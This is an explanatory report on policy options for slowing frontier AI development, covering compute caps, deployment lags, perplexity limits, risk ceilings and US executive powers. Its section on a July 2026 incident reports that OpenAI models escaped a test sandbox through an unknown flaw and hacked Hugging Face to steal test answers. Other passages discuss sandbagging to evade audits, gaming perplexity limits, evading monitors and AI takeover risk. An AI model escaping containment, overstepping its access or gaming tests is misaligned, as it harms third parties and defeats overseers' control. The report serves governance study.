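# Slowing frontier AI development: what national leaders can do and what needs international agreement

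## What slowing AI development means and who could order it

Slowing frontier AI development means deliberately delaying when developers build AI systems above a chosen level of capability. Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the newest models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term includes systems that a company uses internally but has not released. Proposals range from limits on the computing power that goes into new models to an outright ban. They also differ in who would give the order, which developers it would bind and how long it would last.

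### How developers build frontier models

Developers need compute, which refers both to the chips, data centres and electricity used for AI and to the number of calculations the chips perform. They use some of it for training, which means building a model or improving an existing one. The developer feeds the model large amounts of data, or sets it tasks and rewards good results, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to improve its performance. Inference means running the finished model, for instance when a customer asks a chatbot a question. Many chips can do both, so a company that stops training can sell the freed capacity to customers.

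Companies also use inference to develop their next models. Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of designing and training better AI systems. An August 2026 report from the think tank IFP divides that work into software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. Automation of the engineering work is well advanced. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's engineers were also shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, though the volume of code is a loose measure of research progress.

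If AI systems took over the whole process, each generation could build its successor, perhaps faster than people could. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It is less clear how much faster capabilities would then grow. In the worst case that IFP considers, jumps as large as the one Anthropic's Mythos model made in hacking ability would come every week or every day, leaving governments almost no time to react to one before the next. But full automation might only keep the present trend going if training data runs short or progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, fails to carry over to messier work. Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos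 models on a steeper trend, but as of August 2026 the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up.

### Pacing, pauses and prohibitions

The broadest term for a slowdown is pacing, which the AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier*, uses for any measure that moderates when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability. The strictest form is a pause, a temporary stop to improving frontier models, including those that companies keep to themselves. The group suggests that a government could impose a pause by making companies use all their compute for inference for outside customers. The companies would still earn money from existing models but would have no chips left for frontier training. They could still make a little progress, because engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might generate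 training data to use later.

A prohibition has no end date. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a Statement on Superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The ban would be permanent if those conditions were never met.

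A hypothetical example shows how a slowdown, a pause and a prohibition differ. Suppose developers working at full speed would reach a certain capability in 12 months. A rule that halves their speed would move the date to 24 months. A six-month pause, followed by a return to full speed, would move it only to 18 months, although the pause is much harsher while it lasts. Under a prohibition, there would be no expected date until someone lifted it.

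IFP criticizes the term "pacing" as vague. In its own version, companies would carry on as normal until their automated research crossed a danger threshold set in advance. They would then have reason to move compute and staff from the risky work to safety research or to spreading the use of existing models. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster under this scheme than they do today. Supporters of pacing can therefore disagree about whether AI should advance more slowly than it does now.

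Governments can also delay a model's release. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration forced OpenAI to postpone the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Such orders keep a model from the public, but unless they also cover internal use, the company can still use it to build the next one.

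### National executives and a global authority

A national executive, meaning a president or prime minister and the departments under them, has only the powers that the country's laws grant, and courts or the legislature can challenge its decisions. Its authority does not extend to developers abroad. The US president has more direct influence over frontier AI than any other leader because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies, but cannot give orders to Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, or to the Chinese government.

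A global authority could make and enforce rules for every AI developer in every country. No such body exists, but imagining one helps separate the problems that arise because a leader governs only one country from those that any authority would face. A president who orders a halt has to worry about foreign companies that carry on, which would not be a problem for a global authority with working enforcement. Both would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, find developers who hide their work, and judge when to let development resume.

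Agreements between governments fall between the two, and an agreement can be worth having without including every country. In a comment reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that the United States and China seem to be enough to begin with. The two governments had planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026. Others ask whether an agreement is necessary. *America First*, by mtslive, maintains that only one country can build a frontier model. If so, the United States might be able to slow frontier development by itself.

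### The July 2026 breach

For years the people who wanted to slow AI were mostly academics, sceptics of the technology and local opponents of data centres, according to the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Developers then began to join them, and on 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July OpenAI lost control of some of its models.

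OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack computer systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for the test. The test environment had no direct internet connection, and the models' only outside access was through an intermediary program that let them install software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a previously unknown flaw in that program and worked their way through the company's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the exercises. They then broke into its systems with stolen credentials and further unknown flaws, and took test solutions from its production database.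 OpenAI attributes this to the models being "hyperfocused" on solving the exercises.

The escape attempt began around 9 July, and the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters reporting cited in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI staff connected the intrusion to their own test only on the weekend of 18 July. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public a day later. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and reported it to the FBI. The agents had also run code through an unsecured access point belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer said nobody had compromised Modal's own platform.

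OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society prepares, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The pause was short. OpenAI largely restarted training once it had strengthened its safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The prototype matters to anyone designing a limit because a government that controlled only public releases would have had no occasion to examine it.

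### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would allow the world to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down now. It argues that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

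The signatories are unusually senior. They include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatories, according to Willison, a software developer who writes a widely read blog.

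Most employees did not sign. In a first-day tally that thezvi reproduced, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories also disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government steps in.

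The signatories say that competitive pressure is too strong for any company or country to slow down alone. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down rather than none, but each does better commercially by carrying on, whatever its rivals choose. Companies also have no reliable way to check whether a rival has slowed down. If they agreed among themselves to hold back products, they might break antitrust law, a problem that the OpenAI signatory Geoff Penington raised.

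### Objections to the statement

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded bluntly to all this: "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* observed that the criticism stings because some signatories set the pace themselves. OpenAI's pause in July shows that a company can stop for a while. But it cannot make its competitors stop, and it could lose customers to them during a long halt. That defense would be more convincing if the companies welcomed outside rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* cited Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who noted that OpenAI had worked to block or weaken plans in Massachusetts and other states to require outside audits. In September Amodei went further and urged companies to slow down, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI began a formal pause.

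Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep newcomers out. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, called it outrageous for the two leading American developers to seek limits on the whole sector, and warned that a global gatekeeper would fail to constrain China and leave America more vulnerable. The signatories propose no specific rule, so nobody can yet check who would gain. A freeze on everyone's capabilities would protect whoever was ahead when it began, while a limit on only the largest developers would give smaller ones a chance to catch up.

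The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories say the effort has to be international, but they do not explain how to bring China in. The day before they published, China's Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", as The AI Daily Brief noted in *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). The newsletter also called it naive to expect careful technical policy from the current White House, and warned that governments do not give back power they have been given.

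Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the statement too soft. Soares said experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in the same way about its chance of collapse.

Slowing down also has drawbacks even if no rival takes advantage. More advanced AI could bring faster economic growth and cures for diseases, and IFP considers any delay to those benefits a serious drawback. Axios estimates that about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

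The main disagreement, though, is over whether it is more dangerous to keep advancing at full speed or to fall behind China. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause that same week, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

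## Choosing what to limit

To slow AI development, a government has to limit something that an inspector can count or assess, such as chips, computing time, test scores or the estimated chance of a disaster. Chips and computing time are the easiest to count, but a company that finds a better training method can build a more dangerous model with the same chips. Limiting the estimated chance of a disaster avoids that problem, but experts disagree enormously about how high that chance is.

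*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) sorts the proposals into input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development; safety gates, which require companies to meet a standard before they go further; and speed limits, which cap progress in a given period. Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but warns that companies could game them fairly easily.

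In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the United States: a full stop, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using the newest models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. It suggested working through them roughly from the simplest to the hardest. A government could also cap training compute or the supply of chips. In November OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself.

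### A full stop

The simplest option is the pause described earlier, in which companies must use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Auditors would only have to check whether each chip was serving a customer. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose this with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until officials have rules that let some training resume.

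Companies could cheat through their customers. A developer might pay an outside firm to run its model on thousands of programming problems, keep the answers that worked and send them back as training data, while the chips were officially serving a customer. The group would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. Harsh penalties and protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this, but the group would prefer auditors inside the companies with the access of a trusted employee. If a company's best model scored higher on private tests during the stop, auditors would have good reason to suspect that someone was still training it.

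A bigger problem is that progress can speed up when the stop ends. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes that the stock of compute doubles every six months, whether or not companies are using it to improve their models. After a one-year stop, a company would have four times as much compute for research. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so the company's research would restart at twice its old pace. Researchers use the term "overhang" for progress that a limit holds back and that can arrive quickly once the limit ends.

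### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government could slow research without stopping it by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. In the AI Futures Project's example, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for improving their models. Gan assumes that a company at full speed uses 50% for this, so the rule would cut research compute to a tenth. With the diminishing returns Gan assumes, that would slow research by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten).

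The real effect would be smaller because safety research also produces ideas that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this spillover is worth another 5% of compute, which brings the slowdown to a factor of about 2.2. The slowdown would also fade as the stock of compute grew. If the stock doubled every six months, 10% of it would equal the original 50% after about 14 months. Officials would have to keep raising the minimum shares to maintain the slowdown.

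Companies would have an incentive to label capability research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell the difference. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for instance, could count as either. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that a company that used it for capability research would fund the research alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Companies might, however, protect their best designs by keeping them out of safety experiments, and the results might then not apply to their real products. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions to publication, and move towards 25% once the work was producing useful safety results.

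In November two members of the group turned the idea into a more detailed plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In the plan's example disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% for customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI self-improvement, by about a year. They do not expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

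The disclosures would draw on a company database of the chip-hours used by every job, along with details such as the model and the type of work. On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%. With Gan's diminishing returns, its research would run about 18% faster than the cap was meant to allow.

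Continued rapid growth in capabilities would be the best evidence that the shares were set too low. The AI Futures Project suggests tracking capabilities with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index's statistical method puts models and tests on one scale, so analysts can compare models that took different tests. A company might respond by training its models to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could look for hidden ability by giving a model some extra training on AI research tasks, and search the company's records for signs that it had taught the model to underperform.

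### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

The group's third option is to restrict the AI systems that help researchers, rather than compute. The group's best guess at a rule would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a model finished training in January, customers might start using it within weeks, but the developer's own AI researchers would have to wait until October.

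The rule would have the largest effect when AI was improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model would then be furthest behind the newest ones. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly therefore have less reason to object, since they should expect researchers to lose little by using older models. The rule would also give the public experience with each model before it helped to build its successors, and would delay the point at which the AI systems doing the research were capable enough to sabotage it.

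Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days.

To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. Fixing the company's billing software clearly would not count, but speeding up software used for both customer service and training is harder to classify. Exceptions for safety testing would help researchers but create more borderline cases. A company could also break the rule using chips that the auditors did not know about, so Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even this rule needs a verified account of the company's compute. A jump in research output soon after each new model finished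 training would be a warning sign, because the rule should have kept that model out of the research at that point.

It is not obvious whether a waiting period or a cap on research compute would work better. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates the cap as about as good as the waiting period or slightly better. It favors combining the two if politics allowed, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has more benefits in the long run.

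### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute limits the number of calculations a developer may use to build one model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. A common threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety, covers models above that threshold. An auditor can estimate a model's total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

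Figures that Anthropic published on 4 December suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ is already too high to cover many frontier models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with less compute than that, including some that set performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which gets more capability from the same compute.

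*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. After two years, a developer training at a fixed cap of 10²⁶ FLOP could build a model that would have taken 36 times as much compute when the cap began. To keep the cap equally strict, the government would have to divide it by six every year and guess the rate of progress in advance.

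Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At a sixfold yearly improvement, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

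A cap on single training runs also leaves loopholes. A company could use unlimited compute on experiments that made its next run more efficient, or train one model to produce data for another. Officials would know the cap was failing if models trained within the cap could do what had recently required more compute than it allowed.

Kaplan's disclosure also raises a concern about international agreements. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) worried that if frontier models need so little compute, data centres too small for inspectors to monitor could soon train dangerous ones. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the largest, so Mythos may have used more compute.

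### Limits on chip supply

A government could also step in earlier by restricting how many new AI chips companies can buy or install. The AI Futures Project mentions this only briefly, as something a president might do under the Defense Production Act, which gives the US government some control over industry. The next section discusses whether the law allows this.

A supply limit has a clear advantage over a pause because it keeps companies from adding to the stock of chips they could turn back to research when the restrictions end. But it would not stop algorithms from improving. If Ho and colleagues' estimate held, after a year companies could use their existing chips to train models that would previously have required six times as many. They could also move chips from customers to research. A freeze on supply would therefore slow development for a while but could not hold capabilities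 at a fixed level. It would also raise costs for everyone who uses AI, including people whose work is unrelated to frontier research.

Officials could compare the number of chips that manufacturers sold with the number that data centres reported. A growing gap would suggest that companies were hiding chips. Companies could also rent chips abroad, where their own country's rules might not apply.

### Capability limits and perplexity

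All of these rules restrict what goes into AI development or how companies do it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, instead proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as a common measure, as their chief scientist had proposed eight days earlier.

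Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the loss, which it also calls log-perplexity. The proposal uses the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

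Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a model's general intelligence comes mostly from this stage. Perplexity would therefore give developers a common measure of progress, regardless of how much of the research AI systems were doing. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. For example, they might first need a replacement for current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

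As a first step, OpenAI published scores for 13 models, using a test set from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the newer rate, OpenAI would cross Pachocki's whole 0.68–0.70 window in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the old rate. If negotiators took a few months to agree on a limit inside that window, models might already have passed it.

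In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reported a wider gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. The scores are not perfectly comparable because the evaluation settings differed, but a 22-point gap is hard to dismiss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted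 that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Kaplan also warned that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment risks, and that they could use the delay to find better training methods. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model's capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring with a measure of how much AI contributes to building new systems. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work.

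Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 12, but one company divides it into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove that difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a neutral organisation could fairly easily create a shared test set.

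Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to any Z in the test, making its perplexity infinite. Auditors would spot such a crude trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also think companies may be able to turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They still support a perplexity limit as a start, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. If loss held steady while scores on other tests rose, that would show companies were getting around the limit.

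The November proposal leaves the hardest decisions open. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project's fourth option, which it considers ideal if done well, would limit the danger directly. Several outside organisations, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that each company's work over a coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates and require each company to keep its average below a ceiling.

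Companies could meet the ceiling in whatever way cost them least. They might slow down, use a less efficient but safer design, monitor their models more closely or withdraw a model that had tried to deceive them. A compute cap gives them no such reason to choose the safer design. A company with strong evidence that its next step was safe could keep going.

The group's example has three companies and a dangerous period of 18 months, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if development proceeds at full speed. The ceiling is supposed to reduce that to 40%.

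To turn 40% into a monthly limit, it helps to use the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a short period if none has happened yet. Small hazards add up over time and across companies, while the overall probability does not grow in a straight line. A total probability P corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − P). For a 40% risk:

−ln(1 − 0.40) = −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.51

Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. Dividing a cumulative hazard of 0.51 by 54 means each company could run a risk of about 0.95% a month, which the AI Futures Project rounds to 1%. At full speed, the cumulative hazard would be −ln(0.25), about 1.39, or 2.6% a month for each company.

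A longer period would require a smaller monthly allowance. In one version of this scenario, Gan adds a 12-month pause, which would extend the period to 30 months. The same 40% total would then allow each company only about 0.57% a month. Adding a fourth company over the original 18 months would also reduce each company's allowance, from 0.95% to 0.71% a month. Someone would have to decide whether the three existing companies should give up part of their allowances.

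These numbers are illustrative judgements by the people who made the example, and nobody has measured them. Gan describes them as inputs to a scenario rather than estimates of catastrophe risk. Small errors in the monthly figure also greatly change the total risk. If the true monthly risk were twice what the assessors reported, companies that obeyed the ceiling would together produce a 64% chance of catastrophe instead of 40%.

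A constant ceiling may also be a poor fit because the danger will probably vary over time. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. If three companies shared that hazard equally, each would run an average risk of about 0.8% a month for the first 15 months and about 12% a month after that. A ceiling of 0.95% would do little to slow them for the first 15 months, then suddenly require them to cut their risk by a factor of twelve. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer, so it would set the maximum above the average.

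Even 1% a month is an extraordinary risk to permit. The group compares it with aviation, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It defends the higher figure by arguing that even 1% could be extremely difficult to reach while AI is changing so fast.

Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use vague risk judgements to punish a company it disliked. Unfair assessments would be hard to prove. Officials should worry if risk estimates fell without new safeguards to explain the change, or if serious incidents kept happening at companies the assessors had rated safe.

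### What one government can use quickly

For a single government that needs to act quickly, the most practical choice is a full stop, followed by minimum shares of compute once auditors are inside the companies. It could also briefly freeze chip purchases or cap training compute, as long as it did not expect either limit to hold for years. A nine-month wait for new models would take more preparation, because auditors would need to agree on what counts as AI research. Gan's model suggests that both the wait and the risk ceiling could increase global risk if a rival kept racing.

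Capability thresholds and risk ceilings depend much more on judgement. One government could appoint its own assessors, but the United States and China would need assessors whose conclusions both accepted, which the AI Futures Project expects to be harder. A lasting agreement would give them time to try, since it could delay dangerous AI for years, while one country acting alone might gain only about a year. Even a full stop would be harder to arrange between rivals. The group thinks that without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to convince the other that it had stopped.

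## What a US president can order

No federal law explicitly lets the president pause AI training or decide how companies divide their compute. A president who wanted to slow frontier development would have to persuade the companies, stretch a law Congress wrote for another purpose, or ask Congress for a new one. The Trump administration tried several of these methods on AI companies in 2026, mostly to control who could buy or use finished models. Stopping an American company from training a new model in an American data centre is legally harder.

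### Persuasion and voluntary testing

A president needs no statute to call a handful of chief executives to the White House and ask them to stop training. They could agree that day, and a court would have no order to block, but they could also refuse. In June 2026 officials pressed Anthropic to hold back its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and the company declined, according to an Axios report cited in RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Another developer was more accommodating that month, releasing its newest models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

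On 2 June, Trump had tried to make such cooperation routine with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme in which developers let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The scheme does not limit training or internal use.

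The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A later clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the order does not prohibit licensing under those powers, though The Washington Times (2026) described the statement about licensing as a prohibition. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

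### Conditions on federal purchases

A president could also tell federal agencies to buy AI only from companies that admit auditors or keep their research compute under a cap. These conditions could apply to training inside the US, because a contract can cover how a supplier runs its business, but they would bind only companies that wanted the contract.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far this power goes. In February and March 2026, Trump and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record behind these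 actions "slim".

The judge permanently blocked the supply-chain designation but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk (2026). By June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers. A parallel case had a different outcome, so the dispute may reach the Supreme Court. For now, a president seems much freer to stop buying from a company than to make private firms shun it.

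Pressure through government purchasing is also slow. Trump's directive gave the military and its suppliers until 29 September, seven months after the first order, to remove Anthropic's software. The directive did not stop the company's research either, since customers were using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by mid-June.

### Export controls

Export controls work much faster. They let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

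Another company prompted the letter by reporting a way around the models' safeguards that could have given users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The Commerce Department regularly sends similar letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) found the breadth of this one unprecedented.

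Mayer Brown identified two legal weaknesses. The department had apparently never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not yet have that power.

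On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The 2018 act exempts export controls from most of the usual rules for challenging agency decisions, so Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. A week later, 18 days into the freeze, the government lifted the controls in exchange for security commitments from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

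Export law gives a president little control over domestic training runs, because an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. But the law can treat sharing technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, and the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. A president who applied the same rule to every frontier developer could bar all their foreign researchers from working on the newest models, which might slow training considerably even without a limit on compute.

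### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer to giving the president control over domestic compute. It lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. On a literal reading, that could include chips and data centres. The president might order companies to use all their compute for outside customers and could demand immediate compliance. Such an order would amount to the full stop described earlier.

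The act requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. Its allocation power expires unless Congress renews it. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's pacing proposals objected that Congress designed this power to increase factory production, and that a court would be suspicious of a president who used it to limit what data centres produce.

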